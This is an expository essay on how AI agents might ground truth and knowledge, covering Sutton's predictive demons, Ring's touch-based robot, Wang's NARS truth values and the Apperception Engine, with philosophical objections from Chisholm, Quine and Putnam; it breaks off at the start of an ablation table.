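A second demon learned on carpet to predict how long a spinning robot would take to stop. Sutton and colleagues then lifted the robot into the air and later put it on a wooden floor, and each time the demon adjusted its predictions to the new stopping times. The verification principle requires this kind of self-correction, since nobody told the program that the floor had changed. But the program had no sentence such as "the floor is now wood", only a predicted stopping time that became wrong and was then corrected.

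The other two experiments tested whether demons could learn about one way of behaving while the robot behaved in another. This is called off-policy learning, and it matters because a robot can follow only one policy at a time, while there may be thousands of questions to answer about other policies. The robot turned left, turned right or stopped at random for 100,000 steps, a little under three hours, while eight demons each learned how to maximise a different sensor reading. Sutton and colleagues tested each policy ten times from each of three starting angles, and all eight performed close to the best possible. Learning one such policy by following it took about 25,000 steps, so learning all eight one after another would have taken about twice as long. In the last experiment, a demon learned from 8.5 hours of random wandering how to turn and drive towards a light.

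Horde also ran thousands of demons at once on laptop computers, so an agent can check many predictions against its own stream of sensory and motor data in real time. The experiments don't show that such predictions can replace statements about walls and rooms.

### Ring's robot with a finger

In *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021), mostly written by 2013, the AI researcher Mark Ring uses a thought experiment to propose that all knowledge is private and reduces to predictions about one's own stream of sensory and motor data. For example, "my keys are in my pocket" becomes "if I put my hand in my pocket, I will detect my keys". In Ring's view, a person who says the first sentence is conveying that the prediction is very likely to be correct.

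Ring imagined a round robot that can roll forwards and backwards, turn by 30 degrees in either direction, and extend a finger. It has a camera, but the pixels arrive in a scrambled order, and it starts out with no knowledge of what any signal means. A touch sensor on the fingertip reads 1 on contact and 0 otherwise. Every prediction is ultimately about this one sensor:

1. If I extend my finger now, will the touch sensor read 1?
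2. If I turn 30 degrees to the left or right, what will the first prediction be?
3. What will it be after two turns, three turns, and so on? Together these predictions form a touch map, like the numbers on a clock face with the robot at the centre.
4. Can I turn to some position in which I can touch something? If so, something is next to the robot.
5. How many steps can I roll forward before that is the case? This is a measure of distance.
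6. What is this distance in each of the twelve directions?
7. How far can I roll while keeping something at my side that I could turn to and touch? A large number means that the robot is alongside a wall.
8. How many steps away is a position like that?
9. How far away is a wall in each of the twelve directions?
10. Are there walls within easy reach in front, behind and on both sides? Then the robot is in a room. If the side walls are close and the other two far apart, it is in a hallway.
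11. Is there something to touch a short way to the left and right, and will rolling forward soon lead into a room? Then the robot is in a doorway.
12. Which rooms lead to which? The robot could identify a kitchen by its walls and doorways, and a living room by the route from it to the kitchen.

At every level, the robot can check its predictions by moving around and extending its finger. According to Ring, the robot only makes predictions that resemble what people would say about walls, and never assumes that walls exist.

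Ring's construction shows that a designer can define useful substitutes for "wall" and "room" in terms of touch. But Ring chose all 47 predictions by hand and assumed a perfect learning program with enough experience for each layer. Ring left open whether an agent would come up with the substitutes unaided. They also don't quite match the original concepts, because a long row of heavy crates would count as a wall.

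In one of Ring's examples, an obstacle vanishes while the robot is facing away from it. Until its camera shows otherwise, the robot continues to predict that it could turn round, roll forward and touch something. The prediction is false, although everything the robot has sensed supports it. So even a statement that predicts what an agent will sense can be false when all of the agent's evidence is in its favour.

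### Low error without foresight

A prediction can also have low error without anticipating changes in what is sensed. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) used recordings from a robotic arm controlled by a person to train two predictions of its elbow angle over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. The two differed only in how they encoded the sensor readings. One rose and fell before the elbow angle did, while the other followed it. Yet the one that followed had the lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial.

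A weather forecaster who always says that tomorrow will be like today could have a similar advantage. Where the weather rarely changes, this forecaster would be hard to beat on average accuracy but would never warn anyone of a coming storm. Kearney and Pilarski conclude that accuracy alone does not make a prediction knowledge.

They compare this to a well-known case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A driver looks at a real barn in a district where most of the apparent barns are only painted fronts. The driver correctly believes that it is a barn. Whether the driver is a reliable judge of barns depends on whether we count only this barn, all the apparent barns in the district or all those in the country, and no fact about the world determines which to count. Likewise, the error of a prediction depends on which part of the data stream an engineer uses to measure it.

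This is a good objection to using average error to decide which predictions to rely on. It is a weaker objection to Sutton's definition of accuracy, which compares a prediction with the true answer in each state. A prediction that only follows the elbow will be wrong just before the elbow moves. An agent could give those moments more weight, but it would first need to know which moments matter.

Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, showed how one poor prediction can spoil others. They put an agent in a square pen in the video game Minecraft and gave it 100 pixels of its view and a touch signal. The agent learned two answers to Ring's first question, whether it would touch something if it reached out. The first used the pixels. The second used only a single constant, so it could predict a wall only while the agent was already touching one. Kearney and colleagues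 scored both with a standard measure of how much more could be learned from a prediction's inputs. The second scored better, presumably because there is very little to learn from a constant.

The agent then learned to predict whether it could touch something after turning left or right, using first one of the two answers and then the other. With the poor answer, it expected a wall on its left even as it turned away from the wall. The error scores barely showed this mistake, but Kearney and colleagues could see it because the pen was simple enough for them to know where the walls were.

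They proposed that the agent instead examine its own learning process. If a prediction relies strongly on some inputs and has stopped adjusting how it uses them, those inputs are probably relevant. This measure separated the good predictions from the poor ones, and it requires no outside observer. It indicates that the agent has suitable inputs but does not guarantee that the prediction is true. *Introspective Agents*, a 2016 position paper, had raised the related question of how confident an agent should be in its own predictions.

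### Whether a wall implies a bump

Ring's proposal also faces an objection that is older than reinforcement learning. In the first half of the twentieth century, many empiricists hoped to translate statements about physical things into statements about what an observer would sense. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis defended a version on which a statement about a physical thing implies predictions of the form "if I do this, I will sense that". Roderick Chisholm criticised it in "The Problem of Empiricism", a 1948 article. His argument carries over to the robot:

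1. Suppose that "there is a wall ahead" entails "if I drive forward, the switch will send a signal".
2. Adding further premises never cancels an entailment. So the first statement, together with any other statement, must still entail the second.
3. Add the statement "the wire from the switch is cut". There can be a wall ahead of a robot with a cut wire.
4. But if there is a wall ahead and the wire is cut, the robot can drive into the wall without any signal from the switch.
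5. So "there is a wall ahead" does not entail the prediction.

The same argument applies to any other prediction, since something can always cover the camera or make the wheels slip. Adding a condition such as "if the switch works and nothing interferes" would make the translation no longer purely about signals, because the condition is about physical things. The robot could translate "the switch works" too, perhaps as "if I drive to my charging station, the switch will send a signal", but that prediction also holds only if the charging station is where it should be and the wheels turn.

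C. I. Lewis replied in the same issue of the journal with *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948). A natural defence of his general approach is to claim only that a wall makes a bump *likely*. General value functions suit this claim well because their answers are expected values. A cut wire no longer refutes the claim, just as aspirin failing to help one person doesn't refute the claim that it usually relieves headaches.

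However, the probability of a bump signal depends on the robot's hardware. It may be 0.99 with a good switch, and it is 0 with a cut wire. These numbers are facts about wiring, so they can hardly be part of what "wall" means. To predict a bump signal from the presence of a wall, the robot also needs a bridge hypothesis, which is a claim about how states of the world produce an agent's signals.

Ring could answer more boldly that the prediction is the whole meaning of the robot's sentence, which was never about walls as we understand them. This answer is consistent, but it implies that if two robots stand at the same wall and one has a cut wire, "there is a wall ahead" is true for one and false for the other. An agent could also make "there is no wall ahead" true by cutting its own wire.

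According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*, Chisholm thought that statements about how things appear to a person can be certain and are the foundation of empirical knowledge. But his argument implies that an agent needs some further justification to infer facts about things from how they appear, because definitions alone don't support that inference.

### Which belief to blame

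Suppose the robot believes there is a wall ahead, predicts a bump within five steps, and drives ten steps without one. The prediction also depended on the wheels gripping the floor, the switch working, and the robot having judged the distance correctly. The missing bump therefore shows only that the statement about the wall or at least one of these other assumptions is false.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all knowledge of the world in 1951. Quine held that beliefs are tested against experience as a group, and that a person can keep any one of them by changing enough of the others. The Duhem-Quine problem is how to decide which belief to change.

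Astronomers have had to make such decisions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier kept Newton's law and assumed that the list of known planets was incomplete, which led to the discovery of Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, he again proposed an unknown planet, but no such planet existed. The error was in Newton's law, which Einstein's theory of gravity later replaced.

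An agent that can act is in a better position than these examples suggest, because it can test its assumptions separately. The robot can drive back to a wall it has often bumped into and see whether the switch closes, or turn its wheels and check whether the image changes. Each test relies on assumptions too, but the tests don't all rely on the same ones. If the switch works at four other walls and the image shifts as it should, the robot has good reason to give up the belief that there was a wall ahead. It could still assume that the switch fails only at this wall, but it would need another assumption like that for each new test.

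With Ring's layers, a robot that wrongly predicts it could touch something on its left can likewise first check whether it correctly predicts touch straight ahead. The Minecraft agent shows that this check can fail, because the usual error measure gave the faulty lower-layer prediction the better score.

The problem affects statements about the world much more than bare predictions. If the robot answers 0.66 to the bump question when no bump would ever come, the number is wrong whether the wall is missing or a wire is cut, and the learning program can correct it without knowing the cause. To make a statement about the wall, the robot has to decide what the cause is, and several theories may fit the same signals.

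### The past and places out of reach

Predictions are about the future, so a statement about the past must be translated into one. "The switch closed at noon yesterday" might become "if I search my record for noon yesterday, I will find that the switch closed". But if someone erases the record tonight, the prediction will be false tomorrow, although erasing it can't change what the switch did yesterday.

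Other past events leave no trace. Suppose a box stood in the corridor before anyone switched the robot on, and the owner removed it, swept the floor and forgot about it. "A box stood here" and "no box stood here" then lead to the same predictions for every action the robot could take. Anyone who identifies statements with predictions has to say the two don't differ, which is very hard to believe. Ring thought it "not inconceivable" that predictions could one day represent historical facts and even ancient Rome. They could certainly represent what a person would find in books and ruins, but that isn't the same as what happened in Rome.

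Identity over time raises a related problem. In *Making Meaning*, Kearney and Oxton (2019) object that general value functions alone cannot express that the wall the agent has just hit is the same one it hit 100 steps ago, because a value function combines all the agent's experience of similar situations into one expectation. They suggest building a model that relates many predictions to each other, so that the agent can compare situations. Ring's maps partly do this, because two walls in different rooms usually have different surroundings. The robot could also leave a smear of paint on a wall and look for it later. But if it has left no mark and two corridors look alike, there is still a fact about which wall it hit, even if no future signal reveals it.

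General value functions do better with places that the agent could visit but never does, because they predict what *would* happen if the agent followed a given policy. A prediction about the cellar can therefore be accurate even if the robot never goes there. The robot can estimate the answer from similar places, but it has to go to the cellar to check.

A locked room is more difficult. If the robot tests whether driving into the room would lead to a bump, it will hit the locked door whether the room is empty or full of crates. The robot could ask what would happen if the door were open, but it isn't in that state and may never reach it, and the crates on the other side are what make the answer true.

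### Sutton's programme in 2025 and 2026

Sutton has continued to develop these ideas. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from Amii, a machine learning institute in Alberta, summarises a design in which an agent builds its own abstractions in five steps. The agent constructs a feature from its signals, sets itself a task based on that feature, learns a behaviour that solves the task, learns a model of what that behaviour leads to, and plans with the model. If the design worked, it would automate what Ring did by hand. Sutton also presented it in an invited talk, *The Oak Architecture*, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

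BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies in 2026 to found Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton returned to his question from 2001, "what keeps the knowledge in it correct?" He answered that people correct large language models during training and then freeze them. He wants a mind that keeps its own knowledge correct and coherent while it continues to learn.

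Sutton told his interviewers that he has not yet seen a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. Javed limited this claim to systems that have discovered their own abstractions. Sutton considers continual learning in deep networks the most important missing step, because a network that learns from one new example at a time tends to lose what it knew before. He believes the right algorithms can fix this.

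Sutton has also argued that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. This is no longer a fair description of AI in mathematics, where a system can run a proof checker on its own work. In the podcast, Sutton set mathematics apart because its rules are known in advance. His argument is stronger for the physical world, where an agent has to learn the rules.

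Some evidence suggests that predicting a single signal can teach an agent a good deal about its surroundings. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent that had learned to play Crafter, a survival game, without being given a model of it. They changed one detail of a situation at a time and recorded how the agent's prediction of future reward changed. They concluded that after long training, this prediction contained a model of the game. For example, it depended heavily on the tools and materials the agent was carrying, which indicate how far the agent has progressed. But the researchers discovered this by comparing the predictions with a game they understood, whereas the agent had only the predictions.

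### The theory of truth behind the predictions

Sutton's account is a correspondence theory for the predictions themselves. A prediction is accurate if it matches what would happen in the stream, regardless of what the agent believes. Ring's robot is wrong about the vanished obstacle even though its predictions are consistent with one another and with all its evidence. Temporal-difference learning makes predictions consistent with one another, but it is a method of learning them and doesn't define their truth.

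These predictions correspond to facts about signals. Ring extends the account to walls by claiming that statements about walls mean nothing more than such predictions. This claim is pragmatist, and Ring cites William James, who held that useful distinctions must have practical consequences. On this view, the robot and its twin in the simulator are both right when they say "there is a wall ahead".

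Chisholm's argument and the forgotten box are good reasons to reject Ring's extension. An agent can reject it and still use everything in Horde. The agent would treat successful predictions as evidence about walls, but the truth of "there is a wall ahead" would depend on whether there is a wall.

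## Defining truth by the evidence in the agent's experience

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines the truth value of a statement by the evidence for it in an agent's experience, so the agent can work out the value from its own data (*Experience-Grounded Semantics*, 2004). Ring, by contrast, kept the ordinary notion of a correct prediction and changed what statements about walls mean. Wang developed his definition for NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, a program that draws conclusions from sentences in a formal language.

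Logicians usually define truth for a formal language through a model, which describes some objects and their relations in a second language. A statement is true if it maps onto a fact in the model. This suits mathematics, but Wang argues that it doesn't help an agent choose what to believe. An engineer can check a robot's sentence "there is a wall ahead" against a model of the corridor, but the robot cannot consult that model.

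Wang adds that if truth is agreement with reality, and no later discovery may overturn a truth value, then NARS could never assign a truth value to any statement about the world. He designed NARS as an open system, which has to accept any new information its language can express, even if that contradicts information it already has.

This argument proves less than Wang wants because, as Tarski pointed out, a definition of truth need not come with a test. A statement could agree with reality even if no program can ever certify that it does. But Wang also needed a standard for rules of inference. A rule that generalises from ten ravens to all ravens sometimes leads from truths to a falsehood, which makes it invalid by the usual standard. An agent with incomplete information can't do without such rules, so it needs another way to tell good ones from bad.

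### The idealised case

The basic statement in NARS has the form "S is a kind of P". Everything is a kind of itself, and if S is a kind of M and M is a kind of P, then S is a kind of P. In the idealised case, an agent's experience is a finite set K of such statements. Suppose K contains these three:

- A raven is a kind of bird.
- A bird is a kind of animal.
- An animal is a kind of living thing.

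The agent then works out everything that follows:

1. Copy K into a new set, K*.
2. Wherever K* contains "x is a kind of y" and "y is a kind of z", add "x is a kind of z".
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.

Here the agent adds that a raven is a kind of animal, that a bird is a kind of living thing, and that a raven is a kind of living thing, so K* has six statements. The process always ends because K is finite.

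"A raven is a kind of raven" is true whatever K contains, and Wang calls this analytic truth. A statement with two different terms is true if it is in K*, and he calls this synthetic truth. All other statements are false. So "a penguin is a kind of bird" is false for this agent because K contains no statements about penguins. If K had included "a whale is a kind of fish", that statement would be true.

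### Counting evidence

Real experience is incomplete and often contradictory, so Wang replaces "true" and "false" with two numbers based on the evidence. For the statement "S is a kind of P", each known kind of S counts as positive evidence if it is also a kind of P and as negative evidence if it isn't. More general terms also count as evidence. For "a whale is a kind of fish", the term "swimmer" counts in favour because fish and whales both swim, and "gill-breather" counts against because fish breathe through gills and whales don't.

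If w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence and w the total amount, the two numbers are

frequency: f = w⁺ / w

confidence: c = w / (w + k)

where k is a positive constant, usually 1. For the statement "ravens are black", the results with k = 1 are:

| Ravens tested | Black ones | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

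Confidence measures how little the next k pieces of evidence can change the frequency. It is not the probability that ravens are black. With k = 1, after 9 black ravens out of 10, the next raven will move the frequency to 10/11 if it is black and to 9/11 if it isn't. These differ by 1/11, and the confidence is 1 minus that difference. After 90 out of 100, the difference is only 1/101. Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, call k a "personality parameter". With k = 10, ten ravens give a confidence of only 0.5.

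In *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, Xu (2026) uses the same formulas and points out that they distinguish unknown statements from false ones. An agent that has never encountered penguins gives "a penguin is a kind of bird" a confidence of 0, while a completely false statement has a frequency of 0 and a confidence above 0.

In practice, NARS receives sentences that already have truth values instead of counting individual ravens. Defining truth values by counting those sentences would be circular, so Wang defines them by idealised evidence, which he compares to a metre-stick. If "ravens are black" has the values 0.9 and 0.91, it has as much support as if it had passed nine of ten ideal tests, whether a user entered those values or the program derived them.

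This lets NARS give a truth value to a statement about a single occasion. Suppose a technician has given the robot the rule "if brick texture fills the image, there is a wall ahead", with frequency 0.9 and confidence 0.91. The robot's vision program now reports that brick texture fills the image, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. NARS multiplies the two frequencies to get a frequency of 0.9 for "there is a wall ahead", and multiplies all four numbers to get a confidence of about 0.74.

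Wang's way of counting also avoids a puzzle that Hempel raised about confirmation. In standard logic, "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green shirt fits the second statement, so it seems to support the first as well, which is absurd. In Wang's logic, white ravens count against both statements, but the shirt counts only in favour of the second. If the agent has met nine black ravens, one white raven and 999 non-black things that aren't ravens, the two statements have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.999. Standard logic makes both statements false because of the one white raven, whereas frequency measures how well each has held up.

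### Pooling separate evidence

When NARS has two truth values for the same statement from separate evidence, its revision rule adds the evidence together. It first recovers each total from the confidence, since w = c / (1 − c) when k = 1. Then it calculates

f = (w₁⁺ + w₂⁺) / (w₁ + w₂)

c = (w₁ + w₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + 1)

If 9 out of 10 ravens were black in the spring and 81 out of 90 in the summer, the pooled frequency is 90/100, or 0.9, and the confidence is 0.99. The rule would go wrong if both truth values included the same ten ravens, because it would count them twice. As Wang and colleagues explain, NARS therefore pools only evidence that doesn't overlap, and otherwise picks one of the two truth values. (Sources can also depend on each other without sharing any evidence, which is harder to detect.)

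Suppose that 9 of the first 10 ravens are black, but only 2 of the next 10. The pooled frequency is 11/20, or 0.55, and the confidence rises from 0.91 to 0.95 even though the two batches conflict. A birdwatcher would suspect that something differed between them, such as the place or the camera. The pooled numbers don't show the conflict, because 11 black ravens spread evenly among 20 would give the same result. Wang accepts this loss of detail in Temple University's *A General Theory of Intelligence*, because an agent usually lacks the resources to store the full history of every statement.

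### Truth or support

Suppose one robot in a wood has found 9 out of 10 ravens to be black, while another near an aviary that breeds white ravens has found 2 out of 10 to be black. By Wang's definition, "ravens are black" has a frequency of 0.9 for the first robot and 0.2 for the second, and neither has made a mistake.

Wang says truth is "subjective, but not arbitrary". A robot's experience determines its numbers, so the robot can't choose them. If the two robots exchange their evidence, both arrive at 0.55. Wang considers this kind of agreement to be objectivity, a shared or unbiased view that still depends on the experience of those who share it.

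But if each number only describes a robot's own experience, the robots never disagreed, just as two people who each give their own age don't disagree. It is then hard to see why the first robot should change its number after hearing from the second. It has a good reason if both numbers estimate the same thing, such as the proportion of ravens that are black, which doesn't change when the robots exchange evidence. Wang could reply that the first robot can use the extra evidence to predict whether the ravens it meets will be black. That is also a good reason, but the evidence helps only if the second robot's ravens resemble the ones the first will meet, which is a fact about ravens.

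The definition also gives the wrong answer in two cases from earlier. The robot and its twin in the simulator both give "there is a wall ahead" a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.74, although only the robot has a wall in front of it. And a robot with no evidence for or against "a box stood here" gives it a confidence of 0 and no frequency, even if a box did stand there.

Wang's truth values therefore seem to measure support, which Carnap distinguished from truth. Wang and colleagues write that a truth value in NARS measures evidential support rather than agreement with a fact.

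Wang defends this definition by arguing that only an outside observer who knows the facts can distinguish an agent's degree of belief from the truth. The agent can judge a statement only by its own experience, so for the agent the two are the same. Like Blanshard, Wang infers the definition of truth from the test for it, and Rescher's reply that the test is fallible also works against Wang.

Wang also keeps the ordinary notion of truth for mathematics. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, then unproved, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. He holds that its truth value is fixed, whatever degree of belief NARS has reached from the cases checked so far. He treats mathematics differently because its statements depend on conventions. But if an agent can distinguish truth from support in claims about even numbers, it should be able to do so in claims about ravens.

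### Whether the agent can be wrong by its own lights

An agent can be wrong about its own evidence. NARS has limited memory and time, so it often answers from part of its experience. If it has met 100 ravens, 40 of them black, but recalls only ten, nine of them black, it gives "ravens are black" a frequency of 0.9, while its whole experience supports 0.4. A longer search of its memory would reveal the mistake if the other 90 ravens are still recorded there.

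Wang also allows for beliefs that fit all the evidence so far but turn out to be wrong. In his account, believing a statement means acting on the expectation that future experience will confirm it. An agent that says "I strongly believe this, though it may be false" means that it can imagine rejecting the belief later. It would do so on finding that the belief conflicts with what its larger experience now supports, without comparing the belief directly with reality.

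This is a sensible description of how people change their minds, but it relies on two standards. Suppose that 9 of the first 10 ravens are black and then only 9 of the next 90, so the frequency falls from 0.9 to 0.18. By the definition, 0.9 was the correct truth value at the time, since it summed up the evidence correctly. The expectation that later ravens would mostly be black was wrong, and the agent has to score expectations against its future experience, as Sutton does with predictions. Wang says that a truth value summarises past experience and doesn't indicate whether the statement will fit future experience.

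Some errors also never show up in the agent's experience. Wang considers an experimenter who controls what NARS experiences and leads it to believe something false. He says that "false" is then the experimenter's judgment, based on knowing what NARS will experience later. But the experimenter could show NARS only black ravens and then switch it off permanently. NARS would have no later experience for the experimenter to know about, and "all ravens are black" would still be false.

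### Whether the semantics is only syntax

Syntax concerns the forms of sentences, while semantics concerns how sentences relate to what they are about. In *A Non-Classical Syllogism with Self-control*, Li (2012) argued that Wang's semantics is actually syntax, because if someone recorded the whole history of the agent's knowledge base, with every relation between terms in order, truth values would depend only on that record.

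In the idealised case, Li is right about the definition. A synthetic truth is a statement that the agent can derive from K by a rule that refers only to the statements' form, so "true" means much the same as "provable from K". *Syntax and Semantics*, a set of Temple University lecture notes on NARS, also describes the approach as similar to proof-theoretic semantics, which explains meaning through proof. Tarski's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the idealised language is much too weak to express arithmetic. But if we replaced "raven" with "teapot" throughout K, the procedure would give the same results for teapots, so it uses no information about ravens beyond what K contains.

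Wang answers that the relations among an agent's terms aren't arbitrary because they come from its dealings with its environment. This may well be true of a particular agent, but the definition doesn't require it. Someone could type in a made-up K, and it would give every statement a truth value in exactly the same way.

Li also has doubts about the usual semantics. A model in a logic textbook is an object in set theory, which is itself a formal system, so interpreting a word in the model only attaches one label to another. This concern is fair when applied to the engineer's model of the corridor, which is a description and could be wrong. But the robot's sentence is true if there is a wall in the corridor, whether or not the engineer's model includes one.

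### Pragmatism and coherence

Wang sees his view as related to pragmatism. It is close to William James's claim that truth "happens to an idea" as people verify it, and closer still to John Dewey's view that a claim is neither true nor false until someone tests it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine complained that Dewey's talk of "warranted assertibility" was only a way to "avoid the truth predicate and limp along with warranted belief". Quine's complaint also applies to Wang, because he keeps the word "truth" but uses it for something very like warranted belief.

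Wang also compares his definition with what the American philosopher Hilary Putnam called rational acceptability. But Putnam did not equate truth with rational acceptability, as Wright (2000) explains in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*. In 1981, Putnam suggested that a statement is true if it would be justified under ideal conditions, which nobody can fully reach, just as no real surface is free of friction. The equivalent in Wang's definition is a statement with a frequency and a confidence of 1, which would require unlimited evidence, all of it positive.

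A robot in a wood where every raven is black keeps getting closer to Wang's ideal, however many white ravens live elsewhere. By contrast, Putnam's ideal, as he later described it, requires the observer to be well placed to judge the particular statement. For "there is a chair in my study", the conditions include being in the study, in good light, with nothing wrong with one's eyes. Whether someone's eyes are working is a fact about the world.

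The philosopher Alvin Plantinga found a problem with defining truth by a single set of ideal conditions for all statements. Suppose a statement is true if and only if people would believe it under ideal conditions. If conditions were ideal, "conditions are ideal" would be true, so by the definition people would believe it. But if people would believe it under ideal conditions, the definition makes it true now, so conditions are already ideal. Describing good conditions separately for each statement avoids this result, unless the conditions for judging some statement are also the right ones for judging whether those conditions hold.

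By 1994, Putnam had accepted that a statement can be true without anyone being able to find out. His example was the statement that Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe, which is true if she did, even if nobody can ever establish it.

Wang's view has less in common with the coherence theory. In *Semantics*, a chapter of his 2006 book *Rigid Flexibility*, he notes that the truth value of a belief in NARS depends partly on other beliefs, and that the system tries to resolve conflicts among them. But NARS won't accept a consistent set of beliefs that has no connection with its experience. This rules out the past invented by Russell's novelist, which has no evidence behind it. NARS also doesn't need to make all its beliefs consistent, because it can leave "ravens are black" at 0.55.

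However, NARS can revise the sentences it receives like any others, which makes it resemble Neurath's sorting machine with numbers added. In its simplest form, it receives sentences rather than images. A robot with a camera needs a separate process to turn an image into "brick texture fills the image", and Wang's definition doesn't depend on whether that process works. If the process misclassifies a brown curtain as brick, the false report enters the robot's experience as evidence for a wall.

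## Building a symbolic theory that explains the sensory stream

NARS can count black ravens only if something else has already supplied the words "raven" and "black", and a camera doesn't supply them. An agent that starts from raw signals has to come up with the objects, properties and laws that its statements are about. The robot receives only images and bits, so walls are among the objects it has to come up with.

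The Apperception Engine, a program from the AI company DeepMind, builds symbolic theories that explain very small sensory streams. *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes it as searching for a theory that explains the readings and forms a coherent whole. ("Apperception" is Leibniz's word, which the paper uses for assimilating sensory information into such a whole.) The engine therefore combines observation and coherence, which Schlick and Neurath set against each other, and a computer can check both.

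### What goes in and what comes out

The engine receives a list of readings for each time step, such as "sensor a is on". Some readings may be missing. In one example, two sensors produce this stream:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

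The engine also has to start with the constraint that a sensor is always either on or off, never both. Otherwise it could explain any such stream with a theory in which every sensor is always both on and off.

A theory has four parts:

- a list of objects and concepts, which can include ones that no sensor reports
- initial conditions, which are the facts at step 1
- rules, which derive facts from other facts at the same step or at the step before
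- constraints, which exclude combinations such as "a is on" and "a is off"

The engine starts from the initial conditions and applies the rules repeatedly to produce a complete history. A fact persists from one step to the next until an incompatible fact replaces it. The theory explains the stream if its history contains every reading at the right step.

One theory of the two sensors includes a latent object, which is a thing that a theory posits behind the sensory signals in order to explain them:

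1. Three cells form a ring. From left to right they are a, b and c, and after c comes a again. Cell c has no sensor.
2. At step 1, a and b are on and c is off.
3. At every later step, each cell takes the value that its left neighbour had at the step before.

At step 2, a turns off because c was off, while b and c are on. At step 3, b turns off because a was off, and the other two are on. At step 4, the cells return to their starting states and the pattern repeats. This pattern matches all 14 readings. It also fills the gaps by implying that a was off at step 5, b was off at step 9, and both were on at step 1 and will be on at step 10.

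The engine could have explained this example without an unseen object, but some streams can't be explained by sensor readings alone. Suppose a lamp is off at steps 1 and 2 and on from step 3. A rule that turned an "off" lamp on would have turned it on at step 2. The lamp's reading is the same at both steps, so the theory has to posit something else that differs between them. The engine solved this by inventing two properties that work as a counter.

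### The four unity conditions

Explaining the readings is not enough for Evans and colleagues. They also require a theory to have four kinds of unity:

- Spatial unity: at every step, a chain of relations connects any two objects. The relations need not be spatial in the ordinary sense.
- Conceptual unity: every concept appears in some constraint. For example, a cell is either on or off, and each cell has exactly one right neighbour.
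- Static unity: the facts at each step satisfy all the constraints together.
- Temporal unity: causal rules connect each step to the next, and the same rules hold for all objects at all times.

A theory's history never ends, but a program can still check it, because a finite number of objects and concepts allows only a finite number of states. The history must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat from there. Temporal unity needs no check, because the engine produces every history by applying causal rules.

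Spatial unity can require a theory to include latent objects. In one group of tests, eleven light sensors and two touch sensors monitored the same row of cells, and no relation connected any sensor directly to another. To achieve spatial unity, a theory had to attach the sensors to unseen cells and connect the cells. The robot has a similar problem with its camera and bump switch. It can connect the two signals by positing one wall that produces both the brick texture and the bump.

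### The search

The engine starts with a template that limits the number of objects, concepts and rules. A general-purpose logic solver then searches for the smallest theory within those limits that explains the readings and has all four kinds of unity. A theory's size is the number of initial facts plus the number of simple statements in its rules. The ring theory has six initial facts (three values and three neighbour relations) and two rules with three statements each, so its size is 12.

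The engine then moves on to a larger template. It can't stop at the first theory it finds, because a theory with an extra object sometimes needs fewer rules and is simpler overall. When time runs out, it returns the simplest theory it has found.

### How well it predicted

In *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) tested the program in five domains, with a four-hour limit on a desktop computer. They counted an answer as correct only if every hidden value was right.

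| Domain | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | Predict the next state of 11 cells in a ring that all follow the same simple rule | 249 of 256 |
| Music | Predict the loudness of each note or drum in rhythms and nursery tunes | 22 of 30 |
| Letters | Continue a sequence from an intelligence test or puzzle collection | 23 of 30 |
| Binding | Predict light and touch sensors attached to the same cells | 17 of 20 |
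| Occlusion | Work out where moving objects are while other objects hide them | 18 of 20 |

One of the letter sequences began b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d. The five b's in a row make the pattern hard to see. The engine produced a theory with three unseen cells, which started with the letters b, a and b, and a sensor that moved over them in turn. Each time the sensor visited the middle cell, that cell's letter changed to the next one in the alphabet, which gives b-a-b, b-b-b, b-c-b, b-d-b and b-e-b.

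In the first three domains, Evans and colleagues also tested two small neural networks. The simpler one scored 15.5 percent on automata, 1.3 percent on music and 17.9 percent on letters. The other, a recurrent network designed for sequences, scored 3.3, 0 and 18.7 percent. Repeating the previous values did better than both networks on automata and letters. Evans and colleagues attribute the low scores to each network having only one short sequence to learn from. The engine had the same data, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how a network would do after training on many sequences.

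They also describe the engine's performance on letter sequences as human-level. For human results they cite a 1986 study of 25 students on a set of problems called the "Blackburn dozen", but they give no human score for their own 30 sequences, so the claim is hard to assess.

The engine can also infer earlier steps from later ones. On automata, it did much worse at recovering the first step than at predicting the last, because more than half of the 256 rules erase all information about the starting state in a single step. One rule, for example, turns every cell off regardless of its previous state. A theory can still include a statement about the first step, and that statement can still be false. Statements about the box that once stood in the robot's corridor can also be false, even though the box left no trace.

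### Removing the conditions one at a time

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Evans and colleagues removed them separately. The figures are percentages of tasks with a fully correct prediction:

| What they removed | Automata | Music | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
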